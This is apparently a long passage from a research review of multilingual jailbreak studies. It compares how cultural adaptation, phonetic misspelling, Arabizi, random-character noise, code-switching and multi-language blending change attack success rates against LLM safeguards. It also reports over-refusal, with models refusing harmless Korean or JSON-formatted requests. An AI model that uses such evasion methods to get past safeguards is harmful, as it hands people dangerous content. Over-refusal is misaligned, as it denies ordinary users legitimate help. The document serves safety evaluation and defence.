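| Model | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% → 51.8% | 37.6% → 44.7% | 38.5% → 49.3% | 59.8% → 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% → 30.6% | 17.8% → 23.0% | 24.4% → 33.5% | 62.7% → 69.6% |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 25.4% → 35.8% | 35.4% → 46.4% | 58.9% → 68.2% | 68.2% → 70.8% |
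| Gemma-3-12B | 19.6% → 34.4% | 12.8% → 21.0% | 22.0% → 40.2% | 15.6% → 34.2% |
| Average | 29.1% → 38.2% | 25.9% → 33.8% | 36.0% → 47.8% | 51.6% → 60.1% |

Adapted requests succeeded more often than translated ones in all 16 combinations, by 9.3 percentage points on average. Gemma had the lowest rates for translated requests but the largest average rise, partly because its rates started further from 100%. In Thai, Gemma's rate rose by 18.2 points and EXAONE's by 9.3, but both rises covered about 23% of the remaining distance to 100%. In Khmer, Gemma's rise was larger on both measures, covering 22% of the remaining distance compared with 8% for EXAONE.

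Adapted requests succeeded more often than translated ones in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. The largest increases were in Khmer, at 24.4 percentage points for bias and hate and 23.8 for security threats. But adaptation lowered the success rate by 15.5 points for false information in Korean and by 9.2 points for illegal activities in Khmer. Each category has only about 42 requests per language, so individual figures could easily change with a different sample.

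Choi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to cultural context, but their method also changed the requests in other ways. They used the generator from *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which lists the elements that a request in each category should contain, such as an act, a target and a method. It rewrites the English original to include these elements, then adds local content. To take a harmless example, it might turn "How do I bake something for a party?" into "How do I steam songpyeon over pine needles for the Chuseok holiday?" The new question has Korean content, but it is also more specific, and the translated requests were not rewritten this way.

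Choi and colleagues' quality scores show these extra differences. GPT-4.1 rated each request from 0 to 5 for how well it fitted its harm category, mostly by counting the required elements. The Japanese average rose from 3.24 for translated requests to 4.61 for adapted ones. In the toxic language category, translated Japanese requests scored 0.56, so many of them were barely requests for toxic language, while the adapted ones scored 4.25. Among the Japanese categories, toxic language and sexual content had the two largest gains in fit and also the two largest rises in success.

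Better fit cannot fully explain the rise in success. Thai had the largest average rise, yet its fit score hardly improved, moving from 4.17 to 4.31. However, the Thai requests did become more plausible as well as more local. To measure the effect of local details alone, researchers would also need to translate the fully rewritten English requests and compare those translations with the adapted versions.

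### Separating language from setting in ROK-FORTRESS

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, varied the language of a request and the country it concerned independently. The benchmark has 1,235 harmful tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. For 565 tasks with no local references, they compared English with Korean. The other 670 refer to particular places or institutions, and each has four versions:

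| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | original request | local references replaced |
| Korean | translated request | translated, with local references replaced |

Native Korean speakers replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one, for example swapping an American military test site for a Korean one. They were not allowed to use AI tools to write the requests.

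Lee and colleagues measured how much harmful content a reply contained. Each task has a checklist of up to seven harmful items, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity:

risk score = 100 × (total weight of the harmful items in the reply) / (total weight of all items on the checklist)

A refusal scores 0. If a checklist has three items with weights 1, 2 and 3, a reply containing the first and third items scores 100 × 4/6, or about 67. A model's score is its average over all tasks, so it is not an attack success rate.

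Lee and colleagues expected Korean details to weaken safeguards, but found the reverse. On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. The drop averaged about 10 points across models and reached 28 for Mistral Large 3. Moving the setting to Korea lowered the score by about 4 more points on average. The Korean setting lowered scores for all 14 models in English and for 11 of them in Korean. Three of the four models built in Korea showed significant drops when the language changed, so poor knowledge of Korean is unlikely to be the main cause.

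For a few models, the effect of switching language depended on the setting. Switching to Korean lowered K-EXAONE's score by 7.7 points less in a Korean setting than in an American one, and Kanana 2's by 7.0 points less. Lee and colleagues say in a web summary that a Korean setting softened the language effect in "many models", but only these two results remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing 14 models.

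The requests themselves may account for much of the drop. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had refined them repeatedly against American models, using role-play, disguised text and emotional appeals. Translation may have spoiled wording that they had tuned for English. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak tactics, leaving direct requests of one or two sentences, and measured how often models complied. Overall compliance was 9.6%. The average drop in Korean shrank to 0.9 percentage points, but this concealed opposite effects:

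- The five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English.
- The five open models complied 6.0 points more often in Korean.
- Among the Korean companies' models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15.0 points less often and Kanana 2 complied 7.1 points less often in Korean, while the other two hardly changed.

The decrease from 10 to 0.9 compares two different measures, a risk score and a count of non-refusals. Low compliance also left less room for a drop. Neither problem explains why the direction reversed for open models. Their apparent caution in Korean seems to have come from jailbreak tactics that worked less well after translation. Once those tactics were removed, the models showed the usual weakness outside English.

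Closed models may treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. Refusals rose in Korean even for harmless requests on similar topics, roughly doubling in some cases. This caution makes the models less useful to ordinary Korean users. Refusals were only part of the effect under the original prompts. Among replies that were not refusals, Lee and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean.

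### Why adaptation helped in one study and hindered in the other

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Choi and colleagues did not test English, so their results have no bearing on the 10-point drop between English and Korean. The studies overlap only where both keep the language Korean and change the setting, and there they disagree. Adaptation raised the attack success rate on all four models in one study and lowered the risk scores of 11 of 14 models in the other.

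The most likely explanation is that the researchers adapted their requests differently. Lee and colleagues swapped one reference for another, while the *CAGE* generator also filled in missing elements. MSafeTemp supports this explanation. Its local versions stay close to the translated ones, replacing a generic term with a local one and adjusting the sentence around it where necessary. In paired comparisons across up to 59 languages other than English, the local versions lowered the success rate for 5 of 7 leading open models on HarmBench and 6 of 7 on WildGuardMix. Where only the term changed, requests with local and generic terms succeeded about equally often.

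Local terms changed which requests succeeded. Of the harmful behaviours that either the local or the translated version could elicit, only 40% to 45% were elicited by both. Local requests can therefore reveal failures that translated tests miss, even if they are no more effective on average.

The choice of models probably mattered too. Choi and colleagues tested small models, and Lee and colleagues tested mostly large ones. In the MSafeTemp results for HarmBench, local details raised the success rate against Apertus-8B from 10.1% to 12.2% but lowered it against the larger Apertus-70B from 13.0% to 6.0%. The difference in subject matter is a weaker explanation, because a Korean setting lowered the scores in *ROK-FORTRESS* for criminal activity as well as for national security, whereas Choi and colleagues found a rise of 21.3 points for illegal activities in Korean.

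*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark that combines text with images, also found that culturally specific inputs succeeded more often. Lee and colleagues note that it includes newly written questions about sensitive Korean topics. A new question about Korean history may be a harder test of a safeguard, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding a Korean detail to an existing request.

### When a local detail changes the request

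Changing a request's details can make it milder or more serious. Kim and colleagues give the example of burning a flag, which is protected speech in some countries and a crime in others. If a model answers more questions about flag burning after the country changes, its safeguard may be working properly, because the new question may concern something lawful. A judge that applies one country's standards to both versions would then wrongly count the answer as a successful attack.

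Changes in severity can also raise or lower the measured success rate. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that naming a real extremist group or a regional slur can make a request more severe than the English original, even though it keeps the original's harm label. A model might refuse the harsher version more often, which would lower the success rate. Or it might reply much as before and the judge might now count the reply as harmful, which would raise it. In a small check by native or fluent speakers, reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels, but this does not show that the requests were as harmful as the originals.

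*TukaBench* allows a more direct test because it adapted 100 harmful requests to African settings in English before translating them. If adaptation worked by exploiting weak safeguards in African languages, it should have had little effect in English. The table gives success rates before and after adaptation, with the figures for African languages averaged here over all seven.

| Model | English | African languages |
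|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% → 23% | 15.0% → 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% → 7% | 2.9% → 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% → 17% | 32.1% → 37.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% → 21% | 18.3% → 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% → 12% | 19.3% → 20.3% |

For eight of the nine models with detailed results, all but GPT-5.2, adaptation raised the success rate more in English than in the African languages. Much of its effect must therefore come from the new content of the requests. Poor comprehension may have hidden some of the effect in the African languages. For DeepSeek, replies that neither answered nor refused rose from about 12% to 25% in those languages, so refusals fell even though the success rate barely changed. In a separate check, the judging model agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 65% of replies, so small differences in these languages are unreliable.

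The English results could still mean either that models know too little about African institutions to recognise a harmful request or that the adapted requests are easier to answer. *TukaBench* describes the adapted versions as richer than their sources and not directly equivalent. In one published pair about exam cheating, the original asks for a guide, while the adaptation asks what tactics schools use to cheat in two named Ugandan exams. A model could answer the adaptation by describing a known problem, which might be reasonable.

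Lower rates can mislead in a similar way. A model may know less about a Korean military site than an American one, and so give fewer dangerous details even when it tries to answer. Its risk score in *ROK-FORTRESS* would then be lower even though its safeguards were no better. *KSAFE-MM* uses a model to adapt its requests, and tries to limit such problems by telling that model to preserve each request's intent, tone, length and level of safety, and to leave a request unchanged if no substantial adaptation is possible. These instructions don't guarantee that the model succeeds. To check, people who know both settings would need to rate the severity of both requests in each pair without seeing the models' replies. Researchers could then compare success rates only for pairs of equal severity.

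## Formatting changes: spelling, script and layout

A formatting change doesn't alter the content of a request, so it is less likely than local adaptation to make the request more harmful. The main uncertainty is whether the model can still read the new version.

### How spelling and script change the tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary from character sequences that occur often in a large body of text. A common English word such as "design" is usually a single token. *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) gives "dezain" as an example of how people outside English-speaking countries might spell the word by ear. A tokeniser might split this spelling into "de", "za" and "in". Each token has its own number, which contains no information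 about sound, so the model can connect the two spellings only if it has learned to do so from its training text.

A change of script can alter the tokens even more. Many tokenisers first cut text into words with a fixed rule, then cut the words into pieces from the vocabulary. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a flaw in the rule used by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The rule keeps runs of letters together but does not treat the vowel signs of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, as letters. The word नेपाली ("nepālī", meaning Nepali) has three consonants and three vowel signs, so the rule cuts it into six pieces, which the later step cannot rejoin. Typed in Latin letters as "nepali", the word stays whole at this step. In a census of 1,345 text-generation models, 63% had rules with the same flaw, and these models accounted for 73% of downloads.

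This problem is mostly absent in Arabic because modern prose leaves out the marks for short vowels. Adding such optional marks can make a text harder for a model to process, although it clarifies the pronunciation for a person. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares different tokenisers on ordinary tasks, reports large drops in performance when pronunciation marks are added to Farsi. The drop with Llama 3.2's tokeniser was nearly three times the drop with the best one.

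### Unusual text from ordinary users

Most non-standard writing comes from ordinary users rather than attackers. French speakers in a hurry leave out accents and apostrophes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests how models handle such text, gives the example of "d'une" ("of a"), which becomes "dune" (a sand dune) without its apostrophe. Hindi speakers often type Hindi in Latin letters, as in "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"). *The Invisible Gap* (2026) estimates that hundreds of millions of people use digital services through romanised text, and *Script Gap* (2025) reports that 56% of messages at one Indian maternal-health organisation were romanised.

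Romanised spelling also varies from person to person because the languages have no single standard for it. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) notes that models had little to learn from because no large, well-organised collection of text captured the spellings people actually use. Aswal and Jaiswal point out that safety training typically relies on standard spellings, even when developers include several languages or mixtures of them.

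Blocking unusual text would shut out many ordinary users. Aswal and Jaiswal measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, for harmful and harmless requests in a mixture of Hindi and English with phonetic spellings. The harmful requests averaged 420 and the harmless ones 440, compared with 23 and 26 in English. A filter that rejected the harmful requests for their high perplexity would reject the harmless ones too.

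Altered text can reduce refusals in two ways. The safeguards may fail to detect a harmful request that the model can still interpret, which should increase the number of harmful answers. Alternatively, the model may fail to interpret the request at all, which should mainly increase the number of irrelevant answers and also affect harmless requests altered in the same way.

### Spelling errors in Polish

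Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, measured whether altering a text changed how models classified it, not whether it led them to give harmful answers. They gave three downloadable models five classification tasks in Polish, such as deciding whether a review was positive, a contract clause was unfair or a message was bullying. They altered up to ten words in each text and counted how many correct answers became wrong. They chose the words that mattered most with the help of a proxy model, a small classifier trained for the same task.

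The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong, averaged here over the five tasks. Bielik is a model built for Polish.

| Change | Bielik | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing diacritics | 11.9% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Common spelling mistakes | 15.0% | 2.5% | 10.2% |
| Spaces inside words | 27.8% | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| Slips to a neighbouring key | 33.3% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
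| Random replacement of characters | 33.1% | 14.4% | 20.2% |

The mistakes most typical of Polish had the least effect, even though they can turn one word into another. Dropping the diacritic turns "kąt" (angle) into "kat" (executioner), and confusing two spellings of the same sound can turn "morze" (sea) into "może" (maybe). The models may have learned to handle these mistakes from Polish text on the internet. But removing diacritics probably also altered fewer words than the random changes did, because many Polish words have none.

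Bielik's high rates do not show that a model built for Polish is easier to attack. Bielik answered only 33% to 65% of the original questions correctly, depending on the task, and a model that is partly guessing will change its answers easily. Llama's results for contract clauses have the same problem, because it classified only 45% of the original clauses correctly, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Missing diacritics changed 22% of those correct answers.

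The bullying task comes closest to testing a safeguard. Keyboard slips changed 35% of Mistral's correct answers on this task, but only about 13% of the test messages were bullying, so more than half of the changed answers must have involved harmless messages that the model now classified as bullying. An attacker wants the opposite. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that similar errors could help people obtain harmful content, but they did not send the models any harmful requests.

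### Phonetic spelling in mixed Hindi and English

Aswal and Jaiswal measured harmful answers to three versions of 460 harmful questions. The first version recast each question as a hypothetical scenario in English, the second mixed in Hindi written in Latin letters, and the third also misspelled sensitive words phonetically. Since all three contain the scenario, comparing the second and third isolates the effect of the misspellings. Going from the first to the second also involves code-switching, which is a contextual change.

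The table gives the success rate for each version, with the relevance rate in brackets. The relevance rate is the share of non-refusal replies that addressed the request.

| Model | English | Mixed Hindi and English | Mixed, with phonetic misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% (100%) | 25% (99%) | 50% (99%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% (99%) | 34% (98%) | 63% (95%) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% (98%) | 65% (89%) | 55% (65%) |
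| Mistral-7B | 68% (99%) | 74% (94%) | 68% (74%) |

Misspelling roughly doubled the success rate against GPT-4o mini and Llama. Nearly all their replies remained relevant, so these models evidently understood the misspelled requests but were less likely to recognize them as harmful and refuse. Against Gemma and Mistral, misspelling lowered both the success rate and the share of relevant replies, which suggests that it made the requests harder for them to understand.

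Too much misspelling can also weaken an attack on a model that reads phonetic text well. Aswal and Jaiswal had a model automatically misspell another set of requests, and it sometimes corrupted words so heavily that they no longer sounded like the originals. The success rate against Llama with these requests was 46%, and 77% of replies were relevant. Because the requests differed from the first set, the heavier misspelling may not explain the whole difference in results.

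Misspelling no longer made attacks on GPT-4o mini and Llama more successful once the prompts included well-known jailbreak templates. With one template, GPT-4o mini gave no harmful answers to any of the three versions of the request. The templates may have been familiar enough to trigger a refusal however the request was spelled.

To explain the main result, Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each token contributed to a refusal in Llama-3-8B. Sensitive words contributed strongly in the English version, and also in the mixed-language version when they stayed in English. When these words were misspelled, the tokeniser split them into unfamiliar pieces, which contributed little. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenisation is a weak point in safety training, because the model has learned to interpret the pieces but not to treat them as signs of a harmful request.

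This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrow. The researchers analysed only one model and chose a small set of requests for which the misspellings had worked especially well. In their main example, they also replaced one sensitive English word with its Hindi equivalent, so that word's language changed as well as its spelling. The results also don't show that the way the tokeniser cut the misspelled words caused the failure. Those words were also rarer, and safety training may have covered them poorly however they were cut.

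### Arabic in Latin letters

Many young Arabic speakers text in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and writes some Arabic consonants as numerals. The word for "morning" can be written "9ba7". Learners and linguists more often use a transliteration with accented letters, in which the same word is "ṣbāḥ". In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) translated the 520 AdvBench requests into standard Arabic and converted them into both forms. They tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, and read the replies themselves.

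The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Form of the request | Refused | Only translated or converted | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 95.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Arabizi with numerals | 17.1% | 18.5% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Arabizi without numerals | 32.3% | 11.2% | 46.4% | 10.2% |
| Accented transliteration | 35.8% | 23.5% | 28.7% | 12.1% |

In most cases where the model stopped refusing, it misunderstood the request or only translated it. With numerals, refusals fell by 78 percentage points, but unsafe answers rose by only 1 point. Claude 3 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. It misunderstood 52% of the requests with numerals, and its rate of unsafe answers never exceeded 4.6%.

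However, poor understanding cannot explain the whole change, because GPT-4 was also less likely to refuse when it did engage with the request. Among replies that were either refusals or unsafe answers, the unsafe share was 2.6% in standard Arabic, 17% in Arabizi with numerals, 24% in Arabizi without numerals and 25% in accented transliteration.

The Arabizi in this experiment may also have been harder to read than the Arabizi people usually write. Al Ghanim and colleagues converted each letter separately, and Arabic script leaves out most short vowels, so "qalam" (pen) became "8lm". People writing Arabizi usually include some of the vowels. This method may partly explain the high rate of misunderstanding.

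### Script and random characters in African languages

*TukaBench* offers indirect evidence about script. Amharic is the only one of its seven African languages that does not use Latin letters. Native speakers labelled 63% of the replies to harmful Amharic requests as "deflected", meaning the replies neither refused nor gave a harmful answer. The rate for Hausa, which has similar resources, was 10%. *TukaBench* suggests that tokenisers cut the Amharic script into too many pieces for models to understand it well.

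Script is hard to separate from language in this comparison. Igbo uses Latin letters, yet its deflection rate was 51%. A better test would keep the language the same, for example by comparing Amharic in its own script with romanised Amharic. The Amharic labels are also less certain than the others, because the three annotators each chose a different label for 14% of the replies.

*TukaBench* also measured the effect of replacing some of the letters in a request with random characters. On directly translated requests, the success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 1% to 5% in English and from 2.9% to 24.4% on average in the African languages. Against GPT-4o, it rose from 3% to 7% in English and from 15.0% to 35.4% in the African languages.

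These increases do not separate the effect of random characters from the effect of extra tries. Each plain request had one try, while the noisy attack used up to seven versions of each request and stopped at the first success. For GPT-5.2, seven independent tries at the plain rate would succeed at least once about 7% of the time in English and 19% in the African languages, so extra tries could account for all of the rise in English and most of it in the African languages. This comparison is rough because tries at the same request are not independent.

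### Required output formats in South Asian languages

Developers often require a model to reply in a fixed format, such as JSON, so that another program can read the reply. In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested how requiring JSON affected 12 models in 12 South Asian languages. Each JSON reply had to state whether the model would comply, refuse or abstain, and give a reason. In a separate test, the models could reply freely.

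Requiring JSON made many models refuse plain, harmless requests. GPT-4o refused 65% of them in JSON and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92%, though neither refused any in free text. Grok-4 refused only 4% in JSON. Asking models to choose between complying and refusing may have led some of them to treat harmless requests as ones to refuse.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that requiring models to answer in JSON makes them refuse more often but does not stop jailbreaks. When they surrounded requests with jailbreak-style instructions, the models agreed to comply with 51% to 98% of the requests in JSON, compared with 93% to 100% in free text.

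But the requests inside these attacks were harmless too. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia, added suspicious instructions such as a role to play or a different output format, and counted compliance as a jailbreak, even though the model had not produced anything dangerous. In JSON, a statement that it would comply was enough for a model to count as jailbroken, even if it did not carry out the task.

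In one published example, a reply counted as a successful jailbreak even though the model had not followed the attacker's instruction. The attack demanded a different format for a harmless Odia passage about doors, but the model replied in JSON, as the developer required. It wrote that it would comply because the passage gave geographical and population details, which suggests that it had not understood the passage either.

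Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study gives good evidence that a required format can distort refusal counts, but much weaker evidence about whether it prevents harmful answers. The study included only 60 plain harmful requests, five per language, and in free text the models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of them. In JSON, the researchers checked whether replies contained marked or unsafe words, and ten of the 12 models produced such words about 2% of the time or less. A short JSON reply leaves little room for harmful details, though, so these low rates don't show that the safeguards worked.

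Romanising the text lowered the measured jailbreak rate in JSON from 75.5% to 41.6%, whereas mixing Hindi and English raised it. A mixture of native script and Latin letters gave a rate of 48.8%. The models may have refused more often, or had more trouble reading the text and following the format, since a malformed reply counted as abstaining. Because the tasks were harmless, the drop does not mean that the models became safer. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri suggest that tokenisation explains the drop, but the correlations they report are only about 0.3, which would account for about a tenth of the variation. The romanised text was produced by a transliteration program, so it lacked the varied spellings of ordinary users.

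### Failure to recognise and failure to understand

The clearest evidence of a recognition failure is that a model could read text that a filter did not recognise as harmful. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 61% of Aswal and Jaiswal's harmful English prompts, but only 7.4% of the misspelled versions in mixed Hindi and English. GPT-4o mini gave relevant replies to almost all of the misspelled requests that it did not refuse. Aswal and Jaiswal did not report the filter's results for mixed text without misspellings, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the spelling and how much from the Hindi.

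In their test of image generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused far fewer requests when they contained Hindi and misspellings, but a separate filter blocked more of the resulting images. The overall success rate fell from 30% in English to 25% with the misspellings. The filter examined the images, and misspelling a request does not disguise the picture it produces.

Another test is whether refusals return when the standard form is restored. Al Ghanim and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to convert accented transliteration into standard Arabic and then English before answering. Unsafe answers fell from 12.1% to 0.8%, and refusals rose from 35.8% to 83.3%. Misunderstandings fell from 28.7% to 15.6%, so the instruction improved both recognition and understanding. GPT-4 could evidently decode and refuse many of these requests, but did not always do so when they were written in Latin letters.

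Classification tests give less certain evidence. In *BanglaShield* (2026), six models labelled 47.0% of unsafe requests in Bangla script as safe, and 63.4% of romanised ones. This looks like a recognition failure because the models only had to label the requests, not answer them, but a model that cannot read a request may also label it safe by default. Ruling this out would require checking whether the same models could translate or summarise the romanised requests.

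A model can also understand a text and still make a poor decision about it. In *Script Gap*, models sorted health messages by urgency, and their performance was 8.6% worse on average for romanised messages. Their written reasoning often described the symptoms correctly, but they chose the wrong category. A similar gap between understanding and decision could explain some failed refusals, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

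*TukaBench* includes 100 harmless requests, written to resemble the harmful ones, that can be used to check whether a model understands the language. GPT-4o gave off-target replies to 13% of them in English and 39% in Amharic. Many of its failures to refuse harmful requests in Amharic therefore probably come from poor understanding of the language. None of the studies of misspelling or Latin-letter Arabic reports a comparable rate for harmless requests in the altered form.

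A refusal doesn't always mean that the model recognized harm. Al Ghanim and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for a blog post about friendship and love. It wrote one when they asked in standard Arabic, but refused on copyright grounds when they used accented transliteration. At least 14% of its refusals of harmful requests in this transliteration also cited copyright, which was unrelated to the harm.

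## Contextual changes: mixed languages and earlier turns

Unlike misspelling and transliteration, which alter the request itself, a contextual change alters the text around it. In mixed-language input, that text is in other languages, and the language can switch between sentences or within one. In a conversation, it consists of earlier messages and the model's replies. Attackers often also divide the request among several messages so that no single message reveals the aim. This changes the wording as well as the context, which makes their effects hard to separate.

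### Ten languages in one request

People who code-switch normally mix two languages that they speak, but the requests in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) mix 7.8 languages on average. Yoo and colleagues built this benchmark, CSRT, from Deng and colleagues' 315 harmful requests, which exist in English and nine other languages. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each request and asked it to combine them into one. About 21% of the benchmark's tokens are English, and the other nine languages have roughly equal shares.

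GPT-4o also judged whether each reply was harmful, whether it contained a refusal phrase, and whether the model had understood the request. A reply that opened with an apology and then gave harmful details counted as both a refusal and a successful attack.

For comparison, Yoo and colleagues sent the same models plain requests and a version of Upadhayay and Behzadan's Sandwich Attack, which places a harmful question in a low-resource language among harmless questions in other languages. The table gives the success rate for six of the ten models tested, with the share of requests each model understood in brackets.

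| Model | English | Javanese | Sandwich Attack | Ten-language mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% (94%) | 19% (68%) | 21% (69%) | 30% (65%) |
| GPT-4o | 14% (89%) | 21% (59%) | 22% (70%) | 26% (67%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% (95%) | 9% (62%) | 7% (73%) | 3% (80%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% (97%) | 29% (55%) | 32% (59%) | 34% (78%) |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20% (90%) | 41% (68%) | 46% (75%) | 47% (85%) |
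| Mistral 7B | 18% (91%) | 37% (67%) | 39% (74%) | 43% (70%) |

The average success rate over these models was 14% in English, 26% in Javanese, 28% for the Sandwich Attack and 30% for the mixture. Yoo and colleagues report a 46.7% gain for the mixture over English, but the mixture's average rate is more than double the English one. Translation into Javanese alone accounts for about three quarters of the rise, and mixing adds the remaining 4 points. Another single language might have matched the mixture, since Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's unsafe rate was more than three times as high in Bengali as in Swahili.

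Better comprehension may explain part of the mixture's advantage over Javanese, because five of the six models had higher comprehension rates for the mixture. Dividing the success rate by the comprehension rate gives a rough success rate among understood requests. This rate is still higher for the mixture than for Javanese with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Mistral, but it is lower with the other three models, including Llama (43% for the mixture and 52% for Javanese).

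Claude 3 Sonnet was more vulnerable to plain Korean, at 13%, than to the mixture. Yoo and colleagues suggest that its training may have included the original requests, many of which come from a dataset published by its developer, Anthropic. That could explain its low rate in English, and perhaps also in the mixture, which contained more English than any other language.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge and the model version. Deng and colleagues measured a rate below 1% for ChatGPT in English on the same 315 requests, compared with 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the CSRT experiment. Comparisons within that experiment are therefore safer than comparisons with other studies.

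Yoo and colleagues also varied the number of languages. For each request, they generated every combination of two, four, six, eight and ten languages, about 161,000 mixtures in total, and tested them on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The success rate rose with the number of languages. However, nearly half of the language pairs contain no low-resource language, while the ten-language mixture contains three, so the number of languages may not be the only cause.

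Requests that mix two languages are the most relevant to ordinary users, and they also succeeded more often than requests in one language. Aswal and Jaiswal's results for mixed Hindi and English are consistent with this, but they include no plain Hindi baseline, so they do not show whether the mixing mattered or only the Hindi.

The six models understood 95% to 99% of harmless general knowledge questions in English, but 78% to 88% of the mixed-language versions. Some mixed-language attacks therefore probably failed because the model misunderstood the prompt, not because its safeguards worked.

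### Multilingual blending

A second experiment from 2024 reported much larger effects, but it changed the required output as well as the language of the request. In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 120 harmful questions and translated each word into a language chosen at random from a fixed set. They kept a blend only if its translation back into English closely matched the original. They also told the models to reply in the same mixture of languages.

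Attacks written in a single language succeeded against GPT-4o 0% of the time in English and up to 5.8% in Greek and Filipino. Attacks that blended languages succeeded 4.2% to 40.3% of the time, with the highest rate coming from a mix of Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic. Against the older GPT-3.5, the best blend reached 67.2%.

Song and colleagues tested mixed requests and mixed replies separately and report that both were important. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B could reply only in English, and its success rates with blends were between 12% and 14%, lower than those of most of the other models. The high rates therefore don't measure the effect of mixed input alone. The researchers judged the replies with Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments, which may miss harmful instructions in polite language.

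They found that blends of around four languages worked best, while CSRT became more effective with each increase up to ten. The evidence for a peak at four is weak. Across three series of blends, GPT-4o's highest rates came with five, four and three languages. Each step also added a particular new language, so the series don't separate the effect of how many languages were used from the effect of which ones. Translating word by word may also degrade a sentence faster than asking GPT-4o to write a mixed one. With more than five languages, GPT-3.5 sometimes translated the question back into English instead of answering it.

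All the models in both experiments are now old, and newer ones may react differently.

### Why mixing might weaken refusals

Yoo and colleagues propose that safety depends on how well a model handles a language, and that low-resource words in a mixture therefore weaken the model's safeguards. They tested this by varying which six languages they mixed. Attacks succeeded more often when more of the six were low-resource. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern for GPT-4o, with success rates of 13% to 20% for blends of high-resource languages and 26% to 34% for blends of very low-resource ones.

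Besides resource level, how closely the languages are related also seems to affect an attack's success. Song and colleagues compared blends of high- and medium-resource languages. Blends from a single family, such as Germanic or Slavic, succeeded against GPT-4o 8% to 18% of the time, while blends across families succeeded 27% to 31% of the time. They suggest that related languages are easier for a model to combine because they share vocabulary and grammar. This explanation is plausible but not established, since they tested only three cross-family blends.

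Another proposed cause is uncertainty. Song and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token of each reply, which is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many are likely:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible token x. For GPT-3.5, the average entropy was 0.1 to 0.6 for safe replies in a single language, 1.1 to 1.4 for safe replies to blends, and 1.5 to 1.6 for unsafe replies to blends.

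These figures don't show that uncertainty caused the failures. A model that was certain to refuse but equally likely to begin in any of four languages would have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. The instruction to reply in a mixture could therefore produce most of the rise by itself, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the model more tokens to choose from. Refusals also tend to begin with a few stock words, while answers can begin in many ways, so answers should have higher entropy whatever made the model answer.

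A more specific explanation is that sensitive words lose influence when the language around them changes. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, studied ten languages mixed with English. Each sentence kept the grammar of the non-English language and took about 40% of its content from English. For requests with no local references, mixing raised the average attack success rate from 9% to 68% for Phi-4B, from 28% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 18% to 72% for Mistral-7B.

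Those increases are hard to interpret. They were measured against unmixed English, so they include any effect the other language has on its own. The unmixed rates are also all consistent with 74 requests per language, while the mixed rates are not, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same requests.

To look for the cause, Banerjee and colleagues estimated how much each word of a request contributed to the model's reply. They ranked the words by contribution and measured how far a word fell:

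loss of influence = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in the mixed version)

If "bread" fell from first place to fourth, the loss would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A fall from fourth place to tenth would be a loss of only 0.15, so the measure mostly reflects changes at the top of the ranking.

In their main Hindi–English example, the contribution of a sensitive word switched to Hindi fell from 0.92 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two sensitive words that stayed in English also lost about half or more of their contribution. This suggests that the language of the surrounding text matters, as well as that of the word itself. In Llama-3-8B, however, Aswal and Jaiswal found that sensitive words that stayed in English kept a strong influence in mixed text and lost it only when misspelled.

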